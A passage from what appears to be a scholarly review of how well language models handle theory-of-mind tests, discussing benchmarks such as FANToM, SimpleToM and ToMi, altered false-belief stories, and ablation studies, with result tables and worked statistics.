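In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) looked for a more systematic pattern in GPT-3. They put up to 35 solved examples of the same question type in the prompt and took the option the model rated most probable as its answer. GPT-3 reached 55% accuracy on the development set. Questions about the main actor make up 1,413 of the 1,954 items, and GPT-3 did 5 to 15 points better on these than on questions about anyone else. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children over the summer.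 Asked what Tracy will want to do next, GPT-3 chose "save up for a vacation", which is a better guess about Aubrey.

They suggest the training text is responsible. Most writing follows one protagonist at a time and describes that person's thoughts but only mentions other people, so a model gets less practice at working out what the others want. The gap shrank in later models but didn't disappear. In a 2023 addition to the paper, GPT-4 scored 79% on 400 of the items without any examples, and was still about 7 points worse on questions about people other than the main actor.

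GPT-3 did worst on questions about what someone needed to do beforehand and best on questions about the main actor's motives and what happened to them. BERT-large had done relatively well on the first kind, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't lie only in the questions. BERT-large may have learned to tell earlier events from later ones when it was trained on Social IQa.

A model's score also depends on how the question is asked. One instruction-trained version of GPT-3 scored 53% when researchers compared the probabilities it gave the options, but no better than chance when it had to reply with A, B or C. Its knowledge of people can't have changed between the two tests, so some apparent inconsistency in models of this period comes only from the answer format.

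ToMi gives a cleaner comparison because it includes both factual and belief questions. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 90–100% of the factual questions right but only 55–60% of the belief questions, where guessing gives 50%. It could evidently follow where the object went, but with a few examples it tended to answer with the object's last location, which is right for a character who saw the move and wrong for one who had left. In the 2023 addition, GPT-4 got 59% of the belief questions right.

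### Several questions about one piece of knowledge

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *FANToM*, built consistency into the score. In one of their conversations, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda tells the others about her golden retriever. Several types of question then depend on who heard this:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (a choice between two answers)
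- Who can answer the question about the breed? (a list)
- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? (a list)
- Can David answer the question? (yes or no, for each character in turn)
- Does Sally know about the golden retriever? (yes or no, for each character in turn)

The strict score credits a model only if it gets all of these right. (An even stricter version adds a question about Kailey's belief that the model has to answer in its own words.) If a model is right 90% of the time on each of the five types, and its mistakes are unrelated, it gets all five right in

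$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59$$

or 59% of cases. If its mistakes always fell on the same conversations, the strict score would be 90%, and if they never overlapped it would be 50%. A low strict score can thus mean that a model makes many mistakes, or that it scatters a few mistakes widely.

The actual test requires more than five answers, because the yes/no questions are repeated for every character. With four characters, a model must give eight yes/no answers, two lists and one choice. If it got each answer right 90% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated, it would get all eleven right only 31% of the time.

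The table shows results for short excerpts from the conversations. The yes/no column is the average of two F1 scores, one for people who know the information and one for people who don't. Each score combines how often the model is right when it places someone in that group with the share of the group it correctly identifies.

| Model | Choice of belief | List who can answer | List who knows | Yes/no, who can answer | All five types |
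|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 38.4% | 25.3% | 17.1% | 61.4 | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT | 53.5% | 40.0% | 43.9% | 64.2 | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 73.3% | 37.8% | 36.4% | 85.9 | 12.3% |
| GPT-4 with chain of thought | 80.6% | 51.1% | 63.6% | 88.5 | 26.6% |
| Flan-T5-XL, fine-tuned on FANToM | 93.4% | 78.7% | 75.0% | 86.7 | 53.7% |
| People | 93.8% | 90.6% | 90.6% | not asked | 87.5% (three types) |

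The human figures come from 11 student volunteers who answered 32 sets of questions in total. Kim and colleagues did not ask people the yes/no questions because these would have repeated the list questions, so people had fewer chances to make a mistake.

Even so, people's eight mistakes, two on choice questions and three on each kind of list question, all fell in four sets. When people lost track of a conversation, they tended to lose track of it for every question. We would expect this from someone who forms one picture of who knows what and uses it to answer each question.

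GPT-4's mistakes on different questions overlapped less. It got the choice right 73.3% of the time, both formats of the question about who can answer 28.6% of the time, and both formats of the question about who knows 29.0% of the time. It got everything right in 12.3% of sets, which is closer to the figure expected if the mistakes were unrelated (about 6%) than if they overlapped as much as possible (28.6%). Some overlap would occur anyway, because some conversations are easier than others.

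The fine-tuned Flan-T5, a 2022 model from Google, looks much more consistent. Its strict score of 53.7% is almost as high as its 54.4% for getting both formats of the question about who knows right, so when it got those right, it nearly always got the rest of the set right too. But a shortcut could also produce this result, because the people who can name the breed are the same people who know about the golden retriever. A rule that gives the right names for one question also gives them for the other.

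Flan-T5's answers also conflicted between formats. It correctly listed who could answer in 78.7% of sets, but got both the list and the yes/no questions right in only 55.9%. So in about 29% of the sets where its list was correct, it gave a wrong yes/no answer about at least one of the same people. GPT-4 did so in about 24%. This is hard to explain if the model uses one record of who knows what, and it fits Sarangi and Salam's later finding that training on FANToM's two-choice questions didn't improve the lists.

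Chain of thought doubled GPT-4's strict score. With it, models were less likely to list people who had missed the information, but most were more likely to leave out people who had heard it. This looks more like a shift towards assuming that people don't know than a better understanding of the conversation.

Reasoning models appear to be more consistent. De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models beat most other models on nearly all the benchmarks in the study. The gap was largest on FANToM, and the researchers suggest this is because FANToM requires a model to get every question of a type right. Distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained on a larger model's output, did much worse than the other reasoning models.

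The newest results, in *Jev-ToM* (2026), are hard to compare with the original ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 64.9% on 154 FANToM items under the label "All", and a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 55.8%. An earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 0.1% under strict scoring in the original paper, so the new scoring is almost certainly more lenient. If so, the new scores don't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna would contradict itself less than GPT-4 did.

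### What Mary knows, does and deserves

The story about mouldy chips comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,147 two-sentence stories. A can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to answer three questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

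The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "believes", so the model has to infer that people can't see through the can. Language models generated 3,600 candidate stories based on ten kinds of hidden information, including faults in second-hand goods and things people keep in their bags. Gu and colleagues kept only those that three crowdworkers all accepted on every point. Random guessing would score 50% on each question.

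| Model | Aware? | Next action | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| o1 | 98.6% | 58.8% | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The last four are reasoning models, and the results don't improve steadily across generations. o1 did much worse than its preview version, and GPT-5, from August 2025, was about as good as GPT-4 at predicting actions. These are averages, but they put a lower limit on how often a model was inconsistent about the same story. GPT-5 got 98.5% of the awareness questions and 64.4% of the predictions right, so for at least 34% of the stories it recognised that the character didn't know something but still predicted that they would act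 as if they did.

GPT-4o's reasoning about another story shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying it towards the community garden. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When prompted to think step by step, it wrote that the neighbour would put safety first because the toolbox contained a snake, but it did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

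#### The effect of a reminder

Gu and colleagues tried several ways to help the models. In one, they repeated the awareness question in the prompt, along with the model's own answer. In another, they told the model to think carefully about what each person is or isn't aware of.

| Model and question | No help | "Think step by step" | Its own answer | "Think about awareness" | Last two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
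| GPT-4o, action | 49.5% | 62.8% | 82.8% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, judgement | 15.3% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, action | 67.0% | 77.2% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judgement | 24.9% | 39.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% | 96.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, action | 58.2% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 94.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, judgement | 10.0% | 35.2% | 25.8% | 79.9% | 90.7% |

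On the ability view, this is a clear lapse, since the model answers correctly once the testers point it to a fact it already has. Gu and colleagues think a model that needs such specific hints can't apply its knowledge independently, and that nobody will supply the hints in ordinary use. The results fit both readings. But noticing that someone's ignorance matters is a large part of social reasoning, so I would count the failure against the models even if the inference that follows is sound.

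Another problem is that the character is unaware in every story, so the right answers are always that the character doesn't know, will act normally and was reasonable to do so. A hint to think about awareness might raise a model's score simply by making it assume ignorance more often, without improving its reasoning. Strachan and colleagues had the same problem with faux pas stories and solved it by adding versions in which the speaker probably did know. Gu and colleagues left out stories with an aware character because a model could answer them correctly from the facts alone, but including them would have made it possible to detect a model that always assumes ignorance.

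### Are some questions simply harder?

A model might do worse on later questions because they require more steps. In SimpleToM, judging Mary's behaviour requires knowing what someone in her position would do, and that depends on what she is aware of. Any imperfect reasoner would lose some accuracy at each step, so a drop in accuracy across the three questions doesn't by itself show that a model reasons differently for each question.

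The size of the fall is harder to explain this way. A model that found the last question too difficult and guessed would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 15.3%, so it must have repeatedly made the same mistake, probably judging Mary as if she knew about the mould. It could also have understood "reasonable" differently, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whatever the buyer knows. Gu and colleagues tried other wordings with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and none of the models scored above 30%.

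Human accuracy is a better check on whether some questions are harder than others. On a sample of 50 stories, people's accuracy fell much less from one question to the next than the models' did. This suggests that the later questions can't be much harder in themselves, although 50 stories are too few to detect a small difference. For Social IQa, we know only people's overall accuracy, so GPT-3's trouble with secondary characters could be partly due to harder or less clear-cut items.

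Comparing raw scores across FANToM's question formats is misleading, because a random choice between two beliefs is right half the time, while a random list of names from four people is right about 6% of the time. Kim and colleagues point out that models do better at choosing Kailey's belief than at listing who knows something, even though the choice depends on the same knowledge. But ChatGPT's 53.5% on the choices was barely better than guessing, while its 40.0% on the lists was far better. GPT-4 did better than guessing on both. Contradictions between a model's list and its yes/no answers are stronger evidence of inconsistency, because they concern the same fact about the same people.

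### Predicting an opponent and playing against one

Riemer and colleagues had models play 100-round games of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always played the same move, and asked them in separate prompts to predict the opponent's moves. They then calculated how many points short of perfect play each model would have fallen if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions, and compared this with its actual shortfall. Random play falls short by about one point per round.

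| Player | Predictions right | Points lost per round, following its predictions | Points lost per round in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted almost every move its opponent made, but it played about as badly as if it had picked its own moves at random. If it had acted on its predictions, it would have lost only about 5 points over the whole game instead of 97. This is the gap between literal theory of mind, which is predicting what others will do, and functional theory of mind, which is acting on those predictions.

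However, the predictions may not show much understanding of the opponent. Riemer and colleagues took Llama 2's and Mixtral's predictions from the probability of the next word after a record of the game. A model trained to continue text will easily add another "Rock" to a long series of them. When they asked Mixtral to predict the move in a question instead, its accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 59.6%, and with chain of thought it fell to 33.5%, no better than chance. Mixtral's high accuracy seems to have depended on continuing the record rather than answering a question about it, which is another case of question-specific performance.

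Including the more accurate next-word prediction in the prompt reduced Mixtral's loss only from 0.88 to 0.64 points per round when it had to answer in words. The newer Llama 3 70B lost 0.44 points when asked for a move directly and 0.21 with chain of thought. Three worked examples of good reasoning reduced the loss to 0.12. Much of the failure could therefore be corrected.

By contrast, the distilled DeepSeek model, the only reasoning model in these experiments, beat the fixed opponent about as efficiently as the simple learning program but got more than a third of its predictions wrong. We therefore can't infer how well a model plays from how well it predicts, or the reverse. The DeepSeek model also did worse than the learning program against an opponent in the same game that responded to its moves, losing 0.91 points per round compared with the program's 0.22. These are small open models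 from 2023 to early 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Do different questions use the same parts of a model?

A model's answers can only suggest whether it has one way of reasoning about people or many separate rules. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the network. They compared theory of mind with pragmatic reasoning, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or a hint. If the two share parts of the network, the model probably doesn't have a separate rule for every kind of social question.

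Among 48 open models tested on 22 theory-of-mind datasets and 16 pragmatic ones, those that did well on one group of datasets tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its results on two general language benchmarks did, which suggests that the correlation does not only reflect better models being better at everything.

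For the internal test, they borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to locate the brain regions involved in thinking about minds:

1. Give the model pairs of story types that are similar except that only one requires reasoning about a mind. In one story, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them while he is out, so he has a false belief. In the comparison story, a printed bus schedule is out of date, so the paper is wrong but no one's belief matters.
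2. Record the activity of each unit (one of the numbers that a layer of the network outputs) just before the model answers.
3. Select the units whose activity differs most between the two types, up to 1% of all units.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model again on theory of mind, pragmatics and general language.
5. Repeat with the same number of units that hardly responded to the difference, as a control.

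In the simplest version, a t-statistic measures the difference in step 3 for each unit $i$:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{a}_{i,\text{mind}} - \bar{a}_{i,\text{control}}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_{i,\text{mind}}^2}{n_{\text{mind}}} + \dfrac{s_{i,\text{control}}^2}{n_{\text{control}}}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the unit's average activity over $n$ stories of one type, and $s^2$ is the variance of its activity across those stories. A unit scores high if its activity differs consistently between stories about minds and the other stories.

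Tsvilodub and colleagues switched off selected units in 20 models, using eight ways of choosing the units. On average, this reduced scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and did so more than switching off control units. It didn't clearly reduce scores on general language. These results supported five of their six predictions. The sixth was that scores would fall more on pragmatics than on general language, but the difference was too uncertain to support this.

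The effects specific to the selected units were small. In the statistical model, switching them off lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 and pragmatic performance by 0.30, but the differences from the control were only 0.06 and 0.07. If these figures are on the same scale, roughly three quarters of the drop came from switching off units in general. The differences from the control came mainly from three of the eight ways of choosing units, which used stories about beliefs and economic games. Switching off units chosen with stories about what speakers mean, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, produced no such difference.

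The selected units may not be specific to minds either. Switching them off harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to objects in a text, to a similar degree. A reader of a story about Tom's keys must track the keys as well as Tom's belief, and a model could use the same units for both. The shared part might then be a general ability to follow a story, which helps with social reasoning but is far from sufficient for it.

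Stronger evidence that a model uses the same parts for different types of question would still count against the most extreme pattern view, in which the model has a separate, unconnected rule for each type. It wouldn't show that those parts represent beliefs or feelings, because the model could also use the same shortcut for two types of question. The model's answers could still be inconsistent, too. It could use the same units to encode that Mary doesn't know about the mould whichever question it gets, but fail to use that information when it predicts what she will do.

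## Do small changes to a story break the answers?

Some changes to a story leave the right answer the same, while others change it. When Tracy presses up against Austin in the small elevator, renaming her Priya or adding a mirror to the elevator makes no difference. But if Tracy deliberately presses up against Austin in a large, empty elevator, she can't be trying to squeeze in, and "get very close to Austin" becomes the best option.

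Testers need both changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should alter it. The first kind shows whether irrelevant details affect a model's answers, as when it fails after a character is renamed or a mirror is added. The second kind catches a model that still answers "squeeze into the elevator" when the elevator is empty.

Changing only the names and places in a story seems to have little effect on how well chat models answer. In 2023, van Duijn and colleagues made such changes to Strange Stories, a set of short stories in which characters lie, joke or bluff. Seven chat-style models did about as well as before, according to *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukács and colleagues, 2026). Most of the dispute is about changes that reverse the answer, and nearly all of the altered stories are about false beliefs.

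### The transparent bag

In Kosinski's original story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. Ullman removed the statement that she can't see inside and added that the bag is made of transparent plastic, "so you can see what is inside". Sam still reads the label, but she can also see the popcorn, so the right answer changes from chocolate to popcorn.

Ullman measured how likely GPT-3.5 was to complete each of two sentences with either word.

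| Sentence | Original bag: chocolate | Original bag: popcorn | Transparent bag: chocolate | Transparent bag: popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She believes that the bag is full of" | 99% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| "She loves eating" (after a line that she is delighted with her find) | 82% | 14% | 36% | 58% |

The transparent plastic barely changed the model's answer for the first sentence. For the second, it made popcorn the more likely answer, so the model had not simply ignored the new detail.

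An early version of Ullman's paper reported a failure on the second sentence too. Ullman later traced that failure to a stray double space in the prompt, which made chocolate the likelier answer again. A double space can't make a story harder to understand, so this is a clearer case of brittleness than the transparent-bag result.

Ullman made seven other changes. Three were to the bag story, and four were to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. The table shows how much probability GPT-3.5 gave to the answer Ullman counted as wrong. The second sentence is about what Sam loves eating or where the man will look for the cat.

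| Change | Wrong answer, belief sentence | Wrong answer, second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend Sam trusts has told her to ignore the label | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
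| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

In the last change, Mark put the cat in the box himself, yet GPT-3.5 answered with near certainty that he would think it was in the basket. Answering correctly requires no knowledge of materials or of what people can see. Ullman suggests that the model had learned a pattern from many similar stories, in which people look where the object isn't.

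These results come from one early-2023 model and one story per change, so they show that such failures happened then, but not how common they were. Ullman chose not to publish a larger set of altered stories, arguing that a future model could learn to pass it without learning to reason about minds.

### Which step did the models miss?

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's changes systematically to Kosinski's stories, which partly answers Kosinski's complaint that Ullman had altered only two of 40 tasks. When the mislabelled containers were transparent, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered correctly only 18.8% of the time, according to Pi and colleagues, who repeated the test and got about 20% for both. So GPT-4 had the problem too, and it must have kept following the label, because choosing at random between the two foods would have scored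 about 50%.

Pi and colleagues wanted to know which step the models were missing. To answer correctly when the container is transparent, a reader has to infer that people can see through it, that someone reading the label will also look at the contents, and that she will recognise them. They spelled out one step at a time and checked whether the answers improved. They used 14 stories and ran each version 20 times.

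| Wording | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent container, nothing added | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She looks at the container and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
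| She looks at the container and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks at the container and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

Explaining transparency didn't help, so the word itself wasn't the obstacle. Saying that the character looks at the container helped, but GPT-4 came close to a perfect score only when the story said that she recognises the contents. The last two rows test other explanations for that improvement. A sentence of the same length about the label helped very little, so the extra words between the label and the question don't explain the improvement. Mentioning what goes on in her mind ("visualises") accounted for part of the improvement.

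Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match patterns. The version with the extra sentence is no closer to the standard story than the transparent version, so familiarity can't explain why GPT-4 did better on it. But they count the missing step as part of theory of mind.

The 90% is weaker evidence for the ability view than it looks. Stating that the character recognises the contents practically supplies her belief, so the model only has to use that belief without being misled by the label. GPT-4 could do that in 2023, but it rarely worked out the belief without help.

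### Ten kinds of change

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested a much wider range of changes. They wrote seven scenarios by hand. In four of them a container has the wrong label, as in the Smarties test for children, and in the other three someone moves an object while the main character is away, as in the Sally-Anne test. (The paper accidentally swaps the names of the two tests.)

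They then altered each scenario in up to ten ways, five from Ullman and five new. Some combinations made no sense, such as an unreadable label in a story without labels, which left 61 altered stories plus the seven originals. Each story has 16 versions of the question, built by Kosinski's method. Some ask about the facts, and in others the character already knows the truth. The 68 stories give 1,088 questions in total.

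The table covers only the two of the 16 questions that concern the false belief, or whatever belief replaces it in the altered story. The scores for altered stories exclude the seven original stories, which Nickel and colleagues include in their overall figures.

| Model | Original, direct answer | Altered, direct answer | Original, chain of thought | Altered, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
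| Llama 2 70B | 61.5% | 45.0% | 76.9% | 43.3% |
| Vicuna 33B | 27.3% | 44.3% | 81.8% | 46.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 92.9% | 42.1% | 78.6% | 47.1% |
| Yi 34B | 42.9% | 47.0% | 100% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 58.2% | 100% | 66.4% |
| DBRX | 78.6% | 50.8% | 100% | 52.5% |

When the six models write a chain of thought first, their scores all fall by 31 to 57 points on the altered stories. The abstract reports a steep drop for all six, but when they answer directly, Vicuna and Yi do better on the altered stories than on the originals. These two gains probably mean little, because each score for the original stories is based on at most 14 answers. Vicuna's 27.3% is three right answers out of 11.

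The chain of thought helped almost only with the familiar stories. It raised the average score on the originals from 67% to 90%, but across all six models the share of right answers on altered stories rose only from 48% to 50%. The pattern view predicts this, since a model that has read many explanations of the Sally-Anne test can reproduce the usual steps when the usual story comes up. But results on the altered stories varied widely with the kind of change.

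| Change | Example | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable informant | A sister who usually lies names the contents | 36% | 61% |
| Unrelated details | Other objects stand next to the bottle | 67% | 79% |
| Someone else's belief | The question is about another character | 72% | 77% |
| Transparent container | The bag is transparent | 39% | 44% |
| Late label | The character filled the box himself | 46% | 50% |
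| Past pattern | The bag has always contained sweets | 51% | 52% |
| Unreadable label | The character can't read | 35% | 27% |
| "On" for "in" | The mangos are on the box | 33% | 24% |
| Automatic change | Green mangos ripen and turn red, which Charlie doesn't know | 56% | 44% |
| Clue from feelings | A gift card implies that the box holds her favourite sweets | 38% | 26% |

Of the changes listed, only adding unrelated details clearly leaves the right answer unchanged. When the models answered directly, they did about as well on stories with these details as on the originals. They did much worse when they had to work out what a character could see or read.

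Nickel and colleagues think a chain of thought hurts performance when the decisive detail comes early in the story. If the first sentence says that Charlie can't read, the model may fail to account for this after writing several more steps. The prompt may have made this worse by requiring the model to state the character's belief after every sentence.

They also checked whether the written steps had anything to do with the final answers. They had worked out by hand what the character could believe after each sentence, and marked a model's chain as correct if it matched one of these sequences. Then they calculated the correlation between correct chains and correct answers:

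$$\phi = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ counts the cases where both chain and answer are right, $b$ those where only the chain is right, $c$ those where only the answer is right, and $d$ those where both are wrong. A $\phi$ of 1 would mean the answer was right exactly when the chain was. For the six models, $\phi$ was between 0.31 and 0.58, so wrong answers tended to follow wrong steps, though far from always.

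Some of the models' errors had nothing to do with the changes, because four of them were already inconsistent on the unaltered stories. In *Probing the Robustness of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nickel, Schrewe and Flek (2024) gave these four an earlier version of the test and counted the stories for which a model got all 16 questions right. The best two models each did so for three of the 68 stories. On the seven unaltered stories, Yi did so once and the other three models never did.

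All six models date from 2023 and 2024. Nickel and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't control the format of the models' chains of thought, and closed models such as GPT-4 so that others could reproduce the results.

### Altered stories and reasoning models

De Haan and colleagues tested reasoning models. Ullman's stories had been public since 2023 and could have been in the training data, so they wrote a new story for each of his changes. They report results for seven of the new stories, with two questions per story. An answer earned a full point if the answer and the reasoning were both right, and half a point if it was close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

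| Change (two points each) | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| The character can't read | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| A trusted friend says what is inside | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| The character wrote the label | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
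| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A phone call announces the move | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 14 | 10 | 7 | 9.5 | 9 | 9 |

The transparent box no longer causes many wrong answers. With reasoning on, Claude answered every question correctly for five of the seven changes. It did worse with reasoning off. Comparing Claude with reasoning on and off is the best comparison in the table because it comes closest to changing only one thing.

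One of Claude's mistakes without reasoning was about Jake, who puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude replied that the label would override Jake's memory of what he put inside. When asked why, it corrected itself and explained that Jake knew the label was false. De Haan and colleagues think the model has this ability but doesn't reliably use it. However, the question "Why?" may have hinted that the answer was wrong, since Claude began its reply by telling the user they were right to question it.

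Every model except GPT-5 scored zero on two of the changed stories. In the first, Adu puts a flower in a transparent plastic bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the second, Adu leaves the flower on a chest and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In both, Adu should see the flower when he comes back. GPT-5 got half marks on the first story.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes seem trivial only to someone who can picture the room. People do this without noticing, but a language model has to work out from the words alone that a flower on a suitcase is in plain view. The results for the other stories fit this explanation, since the shoe box story states that you can see what is inside, while readers of the flower stories have to infer that the flower is visible. GPT-4 missed a similar unstated step in the experiments by Pi and colleagues.

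But Claude's summary of its reasoning about the suitcase also fits the pattern view. The summary lists the events correctly, notes that Adu didn't know what had happened while he was away, calls the story "a classic false belief task" and gives the standard answer to such a task. It doesn't mention what Adu would see when he entered the room. A model that habitually treated such stories as false-belief tests would make this mistake even if it were able to work out what Adu would see.

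More evidence of this habit comes from results on a reworded version of ToMi, which de Haan and colleagues take from a 2025 paper by Kim, Sclar and colleagues. Half of the comparison uses stories in which the character has missed the move and holds a false belief, and the other half uses stories in which the character's belief is true.

| Model | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
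| Llama 3.3 | 44.5% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

The OpenAI reasoning models almost never miss a false belief, but they often attribute one to a character whose belief is true. Always answering with the object's original location would produce a more extreme version of the same imbalance. More reasoning doesn't reliably fix this. When the effort setting went from low to high, o3-mini's score on true beliefs fell from 65.5% to 28.5%, while o1's rose from 37% to 49%. Reasoning models do handle more altered stories than earlier models did, as De Haan and colleagues say, but part of the apparent improvement in belief tracking may come from a stronger bias toward answering that a character is mistaken.

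The experiment with new stories is also very small. Each change has only one story and two questions, so a single badly worded story can lower a model's score by a seventh. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in any of these experiments with altered stories.

### Would people give the expected answers?

An altered story is a fair test only if someone who understands people would give the expected answer. Some of these stories don't meet that standard.

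Both stories about Adu's flower end by saying that he "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away," and neither says that he looks around. A reader could reasonably think the question is about the moment he walks in, when he still expects the flower to be where he left it. The sentence about what he doesn't know also encourages the reader to look for a false belief. In Ullman's story about the cat on the basket, John does look around the room, and GPT-3.5 still got it wrong. De Haan and colleagues left that detail out, so the zeros in their table could come from a defensible reading as much as from a failure to picture the scene. Adding a sentence in which Adu looks around would help distinguish these explanations.

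Stories about people who can't read have a different problem. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn or chocolate. Ullman asks only that the model not choose chocolate, but the sentence it has to complete, "She believes that the bag is full of", assumes that she has a belief about the contents. In the version by de Haan and colleagues, Jake is looking for the way to Leiden but can't read the road sign, and the model has to say which way he will turn. The story gives no way of knowing, but GPT-5 got no points for its answer.

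Loose wording also caused problems. One question states that Jake is a shoe enthusiast and is delighted to find the box, then asks whether this is true or false. DeepSeek-R1 alternated between treating the delight as part of the story and treating it as the claim to judge. Both readings are reasonable, and choosing between them has nothing to do with Jake's beliefs.

The best check is to give the same stories to people. Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people stories with changes like Ullman's, and the participants failed on half of the changes. The researchers point out that many of the changes affect the physical setting as well as what a character knows. Someone who gets the transparent container story wrong may be sticking to the familiar script, or may not have considered that the character can see inside. These two explanations are equally hard to tell apart in people and in models.

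According to Hu and colleagues, the models still did significantly worse than the people in that comparison, so the objection weakens Ullman's argument but doesn't refute it. Neither Nickel and colleagues nor de Haan and colleagues tested people on their altered stories, so we don't know how much people's performance would also drop. Nickel and colleagues list this among the limitations of their 2026 study.

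#### Distractions and missing clues

Babarczy and colleagues gave people and models the same altered stories, with changes meant to keep the right answer the same. They used 34 short stories, eight about people's mental states and the rest about animals and physical events. One version added two irrelevant facts to each story. Another removed repeated clues, explicit mentions of mental states and words that signal cause and effect. Thirty university students were split into three groups, and each group read one version. Five models answered every version five times. A human rater scored each explanation from 0 to 2.

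The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates how each change affects the odds of a higher score. For people, the estimate for irrelevant facts was −1.12 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to a fall in the odds of

$$1 - e^{-1.12} \approx 0.67$$

or 67%. The table converts the other estimates in the same way.

| Who answered | Fall in odds after adding irrelevant facts | Fall in odds after removing clues |
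|---|---|---|
| People | 67% | 22% (not significant) |
| GPT-4o | 34% (not significant) | 46% (not significant) |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 78% |
| Phi 3 14B | 63% | 82% |

Irrelevant facts lowered people's scores too, and no model's score dropped significantly more than people's did. A drop after such a change is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't understand the story.

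The added facts may have been more relevant than the researchers intended. In one story, a captured soldier tells the enemy truthfully that his army's tanks are in the mountains, because he expects them to assume he is lying. The altered version adds that he had suffered a serious concussion in the fighting. A reader might reasonably conclude that he told the truth because he was confused, but the scoring guide gives full marks only for the double bluff.

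Removing clues showed a clearer difference between the models and people. People's scores barely changed, while the scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3 fell significantly more. These three small models evidently relied on clues that people could do without. GPT-4o's drop wasn't significantly different from people's, but with about ten students in each group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The analysis also pools all 34 stories, so it measures how well models infer unstated causes in general, and only partly how well they understand people.

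## Do models do as well on questions they cannot have seen?

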